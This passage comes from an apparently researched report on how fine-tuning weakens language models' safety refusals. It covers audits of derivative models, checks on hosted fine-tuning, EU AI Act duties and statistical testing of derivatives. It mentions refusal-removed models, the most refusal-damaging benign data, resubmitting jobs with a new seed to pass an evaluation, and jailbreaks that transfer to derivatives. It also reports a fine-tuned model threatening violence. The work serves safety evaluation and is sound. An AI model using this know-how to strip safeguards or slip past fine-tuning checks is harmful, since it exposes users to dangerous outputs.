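Dropping the two deliberately unsafe models doesn't narrow the range, because neither is at an extreme. Abliterated, a model whose maker had removed its refusals, scored only 1.9 points below the official one. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, and Abliterated refused a test question about persuading teenagers to take drugs. Either the removal was partial or the prompt hid much of its effect. If the prompt hid it, the audit also understates how unsafe the other derivatives are without that prompt.

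The −14.2 for Aegis has a different problem, which is that the audit probably compares Aegis with the wrong starting model. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one middle layer lie from the official chat model's, as a percentage of the size of those weights. Most of the Llama derivatives were between 0.9% and 3.8% away, but Aegis, code-instruct and the pretrained Llama were all 18.3% away. Aegis and code-instruct were therefore probably fine-tuned from the pretrained model, not the chat model. If so, fine-tuning made both safer, since Aegis is 3.3 points safer than the pretrained Llama and code-instruct is 14.4 points safer, though Meta's own chat training added more safety than either.

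Without those two, four ordinary Llama derivatives remain. Their safety changes range from −5.7 to +6.2, with an average of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 5.0. These changes are much milder than those in the full table, but they come from only four models.

Some of the remaining differences are probably chance. The safety score averages five prompt sets with equal weight, and Han and Takahashi scored the models on about 40% of each set, which comes to roughly 128, 470, 100, 438 and 560 prompts. If the prompts are a random draw from all the harmful requests that somebody might write, the standard error of one model's score is

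$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{0.25}{n_b}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

and the error of a difference between two models is at most about 2.2 points. It is probably smaller, because both models answered the same prompts. Still, six of the twelve changes in the table are smaller than 4 points and could easily be zero. Label errors come on top, because the three judges often disagreed.

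### Why this is not run-to-run variance

The 11 derivatives differ in their data, training method, amount of training, maker and sometimes starting point. Each was trained with only one seed, so the audit can't show how much of the spread comes from the seed.

Fraser's five-seed experiment suggested a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points from the seed. Even at 3 points, the seed would account for about a fifth of the variance among the six Llama models ($3^2/6.6^2 \approx 0.2$) and much less among the Qwen ones. The comparison is loose, since Fraser's team used different prompts and a different judge. But most of the difference between derivatives made by different people probably comes from how each was fine-tuned, not from chance variation between runs.

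However, it is hard to tell from a model card how fine-tuning changed a model's safety. The three function-calling models changed by −5.7, −1.1 and +18.5 points, and the two coding models by −3.1 and −13.5. Han and Takahashi call safety notes on model cards "a poor prior", meaning a poor first guess at how a model will behave. The clearest example is Aegis, which was trained on content-safety data.

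They also looked for a way for companies to avoid running the full set of tests. They extracted each model's refusal direction, the pattern in its internal states that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and compared it with the official model's. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points of safety even though its cosine similarity was 0.97, where 1 means the two directions coincide. Across the 12 smaller models, the rank correlation between this similarity and the average loss on the four axes was only −0.23. To know how a downloaded derivative behaves, a company still has to send it harmful prompts and read the answers.

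### How far the audit generalizes

Han and Takahashi say that their average describes only their sample and is not an estimate for the whole population. Their filter favours makers who document their work. Six of the 11 derivatives have a safety note on their card, compared with 11% of the cards that survived the keyword search. They also deliberately chose varied derivatives, which widens the spread compared with a random draw, and their sample covers only two families of very small models.

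In the audit's two sets of larger models, four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B were on average 1.4 points safer than the official model, and four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B were on average 2.3 points less safe. In each set, the makers of two of the four derivatives removed refusals or trained on harmful data, so these averages don't isolate the effect of harmless fine-tuning. The loss of general ability was more consistent, averaging between 8.5 and 13.4 points in all four families.

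11 is tiny compared with the number of derivatives in circulation. For their 2025 census, Taraghi and colleagues retrieved metadata for 834,963 models on Hugging Face. They then trained 235 models of their own using the most popular recipes, so their settings were realistic, but they did not test anyone else's fine-tunes. Han and Takahashi say it is uncommon to audit public fine-tunes with a shared set of tests. An estimate for the whole population would require measuring a random sample of derivatives, which nobody has done yet.

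### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

The provider of a hosted service keeps the weights and can check every fine-tuning job. Fraser and colleagues saw the effect of this when they repeated part of their experiment on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service.

They set the batch size to 32, the largest that OpenAI allowed, and trained for five epochs. The service kept only the models from the last three epochs. Because Dolly cost more than twice as much as Alpaca, they ran all five seeds on Alpaca but trained only one model on Dolly. Partway through the tests, OpenAI warned them by email that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten SORRY-Bench prompts ask for political persuasion. They dropped those ten prompts, leaving 430.

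On average, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, whereas Llama and Mistral complied with more after fine-tuning on the same data. Results still varied a good deal across the five seeds, at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7.

The job log partly explains this. After about 42 minutes of training, it shows the entry "Evaluating model against our usage policies before enabling", and OpenAI released the model for use 13 minutes later. Fraser and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had built safeguards into its service, which they call appropriate and responsible, but they can't tell which safeguard lowered the rate. A test after training can block a bad model but can't make one safer than the original, so something else must have lowered the rate, perhaps extra safety examples during training or a filter on the finished model's answers. The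 result is therefore of little use to anyone studying fine-tuning itself.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists three checks in current use: filtering the customer's data, evaluating the fine-tuned model, and moderating requests and answers once the model is in service. It cites documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft for the evaluation step. The warning to Fraser's team was an example of moderation.

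The first check does almost nothing for benign fine-tuning, because the data contains nothing to filter. Llama Guard let through the examples from Wang's team, for instance. The second check can catch only the kinds of refusal loss it tests for. Fraser's fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini passed OpenAI's evaluation and later threatened to kill someone for voting. The log doesn't include the test prompts or the pass mark, so a customer whose model passes doesn't know by how much.

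A pass mark removes the worst runs but leaves the rest of the spread between seeds in place. A customer whose job narrowly fails can resubmit the same data, changing only the seed, and will pass if the new model scores 2 points lower.

Egler and colleagues tried a more thorough check, an auditing agent designed to catch customers who weaken a model on purpose. The agent is a language model that gets the customer's data and access to the model before and after training, then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign jobs, its best version caught 56% of the adversarial ones. The benign jobs included fine-tuning on Alpaca. Some of the benign models it flagged had picked up real weaknesses. The scoring counts these as false alarms, though a well-meaning customer would want to know about them. Egler and colleagues say that subtle, unintended safety loss remains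 a challenge for the method.

OpenAI's checks will soon cover fewer customers, because the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning to new jobs in January 2027. Customers who move to open weights get no check unless they run one themselves.

### When a customer becomes a provider

In the European Union, who has to test a derivative depends on who counts as its provider. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks). Those duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and two weeks earlier the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who has to meet them.

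Providers generally have to document their models, including evaluation results, and inform the companies that build on them. Further duties apply only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Providers of these models must evaluate them with adversarial tests and assess and reduce the risks. Models as small as those in Han and Takahashi's main audit fall far below that threshold, so the Act doesn't require even Meta or Alibaba to run such tests on them. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from the documentation duties.

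A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other.

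Training a model with $n$ weights on $T$ tokens takes about $6nT$ operations. For full fine-tuning, the number of weights cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{computation for the modification}}{\text{computation for the original}} \approx \frac{6\,n\,T_{\text{mod}}}{6\,n\,T_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{T_{\text{mod}}}{T_{\text{orig}}}$$

So a customer would have to train on a third as much text as the developer did. A customer who trains an 8-billion-weight model for five epochs on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each processes 12.5 million tokens, which takes about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. That is about 1/55,000 of the lower of the two fallback thresholds. Reaching that threshold would take about 700 billion tokens.

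The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". When this happens, the new provider's paperwork covers only the modification, such as the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, so does the new one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the testing duties.

### Does the threshold measure the right thing?

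The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much refusal a model loses. In Guo's experiment, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made Llama-3.1-8B answer most harmful requests. Even assuming 500 tokens per example, the fallback threshold is nearly three million times the computation this took.

The Commission moves the testing duty to the modifier because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification changes systemic risk. The laboratory results suggest that a provider can't foresee very well how a small modification affects refusal either. The same hundred examples did no damage when Guo's team used LoRA.

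The rule has a reasonable defence, though. It concerns capabilities as well as refusals, and fine-tuning on a few hundred customer-service chats doesn't teach a model to do anything dangerous that it couldn't do before. Anyone who wants an open model to stop refusing can achieve that cheaply, so a careful provider should already assume, when it publishes the weights, that some copies will not refuse. A lower threshold would also make small businesses, such as garden centres, do a provider's paperwork for their chatbots. This defence is strongest for the risk of catastrophic misuse, and much weaker for the users of the school app that Henderson and colleagues imagined, whose owner never learns that the safeguards are gone.

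The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission also says its approach may change as the technology does.

### Where nobody has to test

According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a modified model complies when the modification falls below the threshold for creating a new model.

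The original provider's continuing duties don't clearly fill the gap. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess the model throughout its lifecycle, which the Commission says includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf. But it adds that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model.

Hosted fine-tuning is in between, because the customer supplies the data but the provider keeps the weights. In a footnote, the Commission says that whether the provider or the customer is the modifier must be assessed case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, the derivative looks like further development by the provider, whose duty to keep assessing risk would then cover the derivative. That reading follows from the guidelines' wording, but the Commission doesn't state it explicitly.

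| Who changes the model, and how | Who has duties for the changed model | Must somebody test its safety? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider develops its own systemic-risk model further | The provider | Yes, throughout the lifecycle |
| A customer fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on the provider's service | Depends on who counts as the modifier | Probably, if it is the provider |
| A customer fine-tunes downloaded weights, below a third of the original computation | Unsettled | Nobody clearly has to |
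| A customer goes above a third, on a systemic-risk model | The customer | Yes |
| A customer goes above a third, on any other model | The customer | No, but the customer must document the change |

Nearly all the derivatives on Hugging Face belong in the third row. Hugging Face isn't their provider. In the Commission's example, the provider of a model uploaded to somebody else's repository is the actor who developed and uploaded it, not the host.

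The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't change this for customers, because it is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, and a customer below the threshold isn't a provider. Providers of systemic-risk models send the Commission's AI Office a safety and security framework and a report on each model under the code's safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Those documents cover a derivative only if the original provider includes it in its account of the risks.

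On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office also published new answers to common questions in 2026, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes. Responsibility for a modified model may shift depending on how much it was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. The office expects to rely mainly on technical talks with companies and to use its formal powers only if those talks fail.

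The Act sets separate duties for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. A company that builds a derivative into a product and sells it in the EU may be the provider of that system, even though it is not the provider of the model. The strictest requirements apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postpones these requirements so that technical standards can be ready first.

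Han and Takahashi recommend that companies loading a third party's derivative test its safety before release when the stakes are high, preferably on all four axes and both with and without their patch. They consider applying the patch without any testing a stopgap for lower-stakes uses. In their own audit, the patch lowered the four-axis average of three of the eight Llama models.

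## What a pre-release estimate can say about derivatives

No one is clearly responsible for testing most derivatives, so the only safety figure available for them is often the provider's pre-release estimate, which describes the original model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to the most capable models, a released model that passed its evaluation can have derivatives that would have failed it, and no mechanism checks them before people use them. The gap widens when people fine-tune derivatives of derivatives.

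The harmfulness rate $h_i$ of derivative $i$ is the released model's rate $h_0$ plus a change $\Delta$:

$$h_i = h_0 + \Delta(D_i, s_i, z_i)$$

The change $\Delta$ depends on the customer's data $D_i$, the training settings $s_i$ and the random seed $z_i$. Both rates must be measured with the same prompts and judge. The equation is true by definition, since $\Delta$ is the difference fine-tuning made, but it separates what the provider measured from what it didn't.

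A pre-release test measures $h_0$. With $n$ harmful prompts its standard error is $\sqrt{h_0(1-h_0)/n}$, so more prompts make the estimate more precise. They give no information about $\Delta$, because the provider runs the test before anyone has fine-tuned the model. Suppose that the released model's true rate is 5%, and that $\Delta$ averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly as among the four ordinary Llama derivatives in the audit by Han and Takahashi.

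| Prompts put to the released model | Standard error for the released model | Typical error as a forecast for one derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 1.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 4,400 | 0.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 44,000 | 0.1 points | 5.0 points |

A low $h_0$ doesn't imply a small $\Delta$ either. Guo and colleagues gave two versions of Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training. Neither version answered any harmful prompts before fine-tuning, yet one ended up less safe than the standard model after training on 100 random examples.

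### A few bad derivatives can dominate the average

The average rate over all derivatives can be far above the released model's rate even when nearly every derivative matches it. Suppose a released model gives harmful answers to 0.01% of harmful requests, and customers make 1,000 derivatives. If 990 keep that rate and ten rise to 20%, the average is about 0.21%, or 21 times the released model's rate. These numbers are invented, but Qi and colleagues measured rises of about this size in 2023.

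| Derivatives | Harmfulness rate | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 unchanged | 0.01% | 9,900,000 | 990 |
| 10 damaged | 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| All 1,000 | 0.21% | 10,000,000 | 20,990 |

The derivatives' average harmful-answer rate is 21 times the released model's, and the ten damaged derivatives produce about 95% of the harmful answers. Testing the released model on a million prompts would give its rate to within about 0.002 percentage points but would not reveal the higher average or the damaged derivatives. A small spot check of the derivatives would probably miss the damage too. If the provider picks 20 at random, the chance of picking none of the ten damaged ones is about $0.99^{20}$, or 82%.

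*Beyond Average Safety* proves the same point for prompts: a model can meet a limit on its average loss of safety and still get worse on a substantial share of them. The same arithmetic applies to derivatives. If no derivative becomes safer and the average rise is $m$, then the share that rises by $\tau$ or more can be as large as $m/\tau$. An average rise of 0.2 points allows 1% of derivatives to rise by 20 points, as in the example.

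Equal traffic is a strong assumption. If the ten damaged derivatives received only 0.1% of the requests, the average would be about 0.03%, and if they received 10%, it would be about 2%. A company can look up the traffic if it hosts its customers' derivatives, but not if others run them from published weights.

### Fine-tuning a sample of trial derivatives

A provider can learn about $\Delta$ before release by fine-tuning the model $n$ times itself. For each run, it draws the data, settings and seed at random, based on how often it expects customers to use them. It then checks whether each trial model passes a test, such as a harmfulness rate below 5%.

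Suppose that a share $q$ of all customers' derivatives would fail this test. One random trial passes with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent trials all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. If that probability is 5% or less, a clean set of results would be very surprising, so the provider can rule out a failing share of $q$ or more with 95% confidence. The number of trials this takes is

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

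For $q = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so the provider needs 59 trials. For $q = 0.01$ it is 298.1, so the provider needs 299.

| Trials, all of which pass | Upper limit on the failing share | Failing derivatives still possible among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 500 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

When none of the $n$ trials fails, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many trials. If one of the 59 trials fails, the limit rises to about 7.8%. The provider would have to plan for 93 trials to tolerate one failure and still claim a limit of 5%.

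A limit of 1% still allows many failures among the derivatives of a popular model. One percent of the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face is about 1,500 models.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the price Fraser and colleagues paid to train GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca, 59 runs would cost about $1,030 and 299 runs about $5,200, excluding testing. Larger models and datasets cost more, but a company with the money to train the released model can afford these runs.

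### Whether trial runs resemble customers' runs

The limits hold only if the trials are a random sample of the runs customers will do. This assumption is easiest to defend for a hosted service, because the provider restricts the settings customers can choose and has records of the jobs they ran on its previous model. With their permission, it could repeat a random sample of those jobs on the new model before release. Customers who use open weights have more freedom, but many follow the same few recipes, as Taraghi's census of Hugging Face showed. The choice of seed doesn't threaten the assumption, since the provider's seeds are as random as the customers'.

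Data and training length are much harder to get right. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, LoRA training left Llama-3.1-8B safe with 100 examples but not with 5,000. If a provider ran 59 trials of the small job, all of them would probably pass, and the claimed limit of 5% would be far too low for customers with more data.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* provides further evidence that short trials can mislead. It tracked Qwen3-8B through LoRA training on 5,000 Dolly examples and rated the model's answers with a safety score, where higher is safer. Early in training, the weights moved a long way in a direction associated with harmful behaviour, but the score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1, so a trial that ends early can miss most of the safety loss. The final score also depended on the size of the dataset. It was 3.8 with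 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 with 50,000.

Simple arithmetic shows what a mismatch does to the limit. Suppose that the 59 trials imitate small LoRA jobs, which make up 90% of what customers do. If all pass, up to 5% of those jobs could still fail, but the trials give no information about the other 10%. The failing share over all customers could then be as high as

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 10\% = 14.5\%$$

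The runs also have to be independent. A provider might do 60 runs by training on ten datasets with six seeds each. If each dataset damages refusal with either every seed or none, the provider has tested only ten cases. If all ten pass, the upper limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. Training on sixty datasets with one seed each would be a better use of the same number of runs, because the seed usually matters less than the data and settings.

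Before release, the derivatives don't exist, and customers may use the new model for tasks that nobody tried on the old one. Customers who want to weaken refusal choose their data for that purpose, so a random sample of ordinary jobs doesn't represent them. Trial runs therefore support reasonably firm conclusions about the kinds of job the provider sampled, but conclusions about other jobs depend on a judgment of how similar they are to the sampled ones.

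### Stress tests with the most damaging harmless data

A provider that can't sample customers' data could instead fine-tune on the most damaging harmless examples it can find, such as the selected examples that weakened Llama-2-7b-Chat's safety about as much as openly harmful ones did. If the model still refuses harmful requests afterward, ordinary customers' data is unlikely to do much harm. If it doesn't, the provider learns that severe damage is possible but not how common it will be, since few customers would have such a dataset.

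The worst data is hard to find. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* ranked the examples in Dolly by several published methods, took five sets of 1,000 examples from the highest to the lowest rank, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set. It then measured the share of harmful questions the model answered, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The model answered 9.6% after training on the set ranked highest by He and colleagues' internal-response method, but 52.2% after training on the set from the middle of the same ranking. It answered 84.2% after training on the top set from LARF, a method that looks only at the layers most involved in safety. A provider that relied on He and colleagues' ranking alone would have passed a model that could lose much of its safety when fine-tuned on ordinary Dolly examples.

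A stress test should use several methods and take the worst result as its estimate. The provider also has to repeat the search for damaging examples for each new model, because the examples that severely weakened the safety of Llama-2-7b-Chat did only modest damage to newer models.

One promising source of stress data is a dataset whose examples are all alike. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) sorted Alpaca into 20 groups according to Llama-2-7b-Chat's internal response to each example. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from a group of mostly requests for lists did 15.7% more damage than fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to harmful data. A similar group from Dolly did 16.3% more. The method needs no harmful examples. Some real customers also have data this uniform, so a failure on it is harder to dismiss as artificial.

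### Predicting the damage from a customer's data

If a provider could calculate a job's effect from the uploaded data, it could refuse risky jobs or clean the data before training. The best-tested methods score individual examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* defines two directions in weight space. The danger direction is the change that training on harmful data makes to the model, and the safety direction is the change made by preference training on safety data. For each customer example, the method computes the weight update $\Delta W_m$ that one training step on it would cause in each trained part $m$ of the model. The score is

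$$\text{risk} = \sum_m \left( \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert \Delta W_m \rVert} \cdot \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert \Delta W_m \rVert} \cdot \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right)$$

where each $\hat V$ has length 1. The score is high when an example pushes the model towards danger and away from safety. Dividing by the length of the update removes a bias towards examples with short answers.

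The researchers tested the score on three models and two datasets with two versions of the danger direction. In 10 of these 12 cases, the harmfulness rate fell steadily from the riskiest set of 1,000 examples to the safest. With He's two rankings, this happened in one of 12 cases.

They also computed scores with one model or training method and fine-tuned with another. The table gives the resulting harmfulness rates.

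| Scores computed with | Model fine-tuned | Riskiest set | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Safest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 27% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 71% | 34% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 55% | 22% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 29% | 10% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 11% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

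The sets keep the same order of risk under every change, but the rates don't carry over. The riskiest set gave rates from 11% to 80%. With scores from Qwen, even the safest set left Llama answering 28% of the harmful questions. A provider could use such scores to decide which customers' jobs to review more closely, but not to promise that a job with a low score will stay under a given rate. The paper doesn't report the spread across seeds for these runs, so small differences between neighbouring sets mean little.

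Wu and colleagues tested a related method on models not used to score the training examples. They combined the internal responses of three chat models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, to find and remove risky examples in Alpaca, then fine-tuned four other models on the rest. They measured harmfulness rates on the benchmark from Qi's team.

| Model | All of Alpaca | Random examples removed | Risky examples removed |
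|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 62.0% | 59.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.1% | 41.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24.2% | 22.1% | 8.8% |

Removing the risky examples cut the rate by 63% to 72% on every model, and scores on a general instruction test hardly changed. This is good evidence that part of the risk comes from the data and holds across models. But after filtering, Phi-3-medium's rate was still about twice Gemma-3-12B's, so the choice of model still matters.

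Gradient scores can also work at scale. *Follow the Gradient* used eight GPUs to score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a large post-training dataset, in about an hour. Removing the riskiest 20% lowered the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. In a separate test on insecure code, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance would be 50%. The paper also reports that gradients computed from one model's responses don't always match those computed from another's.

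Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal breaks down more easily when a customer's examples resemble the ones the provider used to teach the model to refuse. They gave the pretrained Llama-2 models chat training plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, selected for maximum similarity to the customer's data, for minimum similarity, or at random. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or Samsum.

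In all eight comparisons without an added defence, the least similar safety data gave the lowest harmfulness rate after fine-tuning, on average 5.9 points below the rate with the most similar data. The direction looks reliable, but the effect is modest. The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the 13-billion-weight model fine-tuned on Samsum. Its harmfulness rate was 80.3% with the most similar data and 70.0% with the least similar, which is still unsafe. In three of the eight comparisons, randomly chosen safety data did worse than the most similar data, so the harm doesn't rise smoothly with similarity.

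Hsiung and colleagues propose that providers keep several models with different safety data, measure how similar each model's safety data is to a customer's upload, and fine-tune the model with the least similar data. That could reduce the average safety loss somewhat. A provider with one released model couldn't use this method to predict the rate a given customer will end up with, because the researchers varied the safety data for a known customer dataset and didn't try to forecast the outcome for new ones.

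Some researchers do try to forecast the rate itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's internal states $h$ over the customer's examples and add the result to its internal states $a$ while it answers test questions:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\, h$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The model's weights stay the same, and the change in its answers is the forecast. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.8% of the time before any training, and its forecasts compare with the real outcome as follows.

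| Training data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some on safety topics | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Instructions, none on safety topics | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecasts correctly show a rise for all four datasets, but they rank both instruction datasets above both code datasets, and the actual order was the reverse. For the instructions without safety topics, the forecast rise was 11 points and the actual rise was 4. The researchers also picked the value of $\alpha$ that gave the best result, which a provider wouldn't know in advance for a new customer.

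The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning, which is a small reduction for a forecast this rough. A hosted provider will run the customer's job anyway and can then measure the rate directly.

### Testing every derivative

Testing a derivative measures $h_i$ itself, so the provider doesn't need to know anything about $\Delta$. It also takes few prompts to find a badly damaged model. If a derivative answers 20% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses 14 random ones in a row is $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%. In the example with 1,000 derivatives, testing each with 14 prompts would take 14,000 prompts in total and expose nine or ten of the ten damaged models. Putting the same 14,000 prompts to the released model would produce one or two harmful answers and wouldn't reveal the damage to the derivatives.

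A test this short reliably catches only severe damage. A derivative whose rate rose to 2% would pass it 75% of the time. The prompts also need to be a random sample from a broad pool, because fine-tuning weakens refusal more on some topics than others.

The number of false alarms depends on the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the 990 undamaged derivatives would produce about 139 flagged replies, which a person could read in a few hours. But the same judge wouldn't work for confirming that a derivative had kept a rate of 0.01%, because its own errors would produce a measured rate of about 1%.

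*Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a more careful pass-or-fail test for this situation. People label a small set of replies, which the test uses to estimate how often the judge errs. It then sets the pass mark to keep the chance of approving an unsafe model below a chosen level, allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The test is stricter when there are few human labels. A very safe model needs fewer prompts to pass than one close to the limit.

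Labelling takes the most work when evaluating derivatives. Fine-tuning can change a judge's error rates, so labels from the released model's replies may not be valid for its derivatives, and each of 1,000 derivatives could need a fresh set. Labelling replies from a few derivatives of each common type would be a reasonable compromise.

Whether anyone runs such tests depends mostly on who holds the weights. A hosted provider can test each model before the customer gets access, as OpenAI did with Fraser's, and can withdraw it later. A provider that releases open weights can do neither. A model-sharing site could do some of this testing. Hugging Face receives roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives each day, and running 14 prompts on each would produce fewer than 3,000 answers, although loading the models would take more compute than generating the answers.

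### What carries over from the released model

Some pre-release findings remain useful after fine-tuning. Before release, a provider can remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test how much real help it could give with, say, making a weapon. Training on harmless customer data rarely adds that kind of knowledge, and in the public audit, general ability fell on average in all four families of derivatives. The test therefore gives a rough ceiling on what most derivatives can do, though a derivative trained on specialist security or chemistry data might exceed it.

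Known weaknesses in a released model also tend to persist in its derivatives. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts generated on a pretrained model worked significantly better on fine-tuned versions of that model than on versions of unrelated ones. The experiment covered several pretrained models and five fine-tuned versions of each. Chang and colleagues similarly found that prompts that worked on one model kept working on sibling models post-trained with different seeds. If a jailbreak works on the released model, a customer should assume that it works on the derivative too.

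The internal mechanism behind refusals also seems to survive in part. Han and Takahashi built their safety patch for the Llama family from the official chat model alone and added it to all eight related models. It raised their safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than they had lost. A single patch could not have helped so many differently trained models if each had lost its refusals in an unrelated way.

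A bad result before release is more informative about derivatives than a good one, because fine-tuning rarely removes a weakness it wasn't meant to fix but often removes refusals. Exceptions include the function-calling derivative of Qwen, which refused more requests of every kind.

### Why very rare behaviours are hardest

Some behaviours matter even if they occur once in 10,000 answers, because the harm is severe or the model has millions of users. They are hard to measure even in a single model, because a tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this as a lack of statistical resolution, which also affects OpenAI's method of simulating real use before deployment.

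Cleverer sampling helps. With the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a tester changes the model's internal states to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. The tester samples answers $y$ to a request $x$ from the unsafe version, whose probabilities are $q$, and corrects for the change using the original model's probabilities $\pi$:

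$$p_{\text{harm}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is harmful}]\right]$$

If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With this weighting, about 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. A tester using ordinary sampling would need about 60 times as many just to see the behaviour once.

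The estimate applies to one request and one model. Repeating it for 440 requests and 1,000 derivatives would take 220 million answers, and the tester would need access to each derivative's internal states. Using the released model's estimate for its derivatives would assume that $\Delta$ is zero, and for rare behaviours even a small $\Delta$ matters. A rise in the rate of harmful answers from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold increase, but a derivative with the higher rate would have a 64% chance of giving no harmful answers to 440 prompts.

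The hardest case is a behaviour that few derivatives have and that those few rarely show. Suppose that 1% of derivatives misbehave once in 10,000 answers and the others never do. A provider that trains 299 trial derivatives and collects 30,000 answers from each, about 9 million in total, has roughly a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour. Even if the behaviour never appears, the provider can't rule out 100 such derivatives among 10,000.
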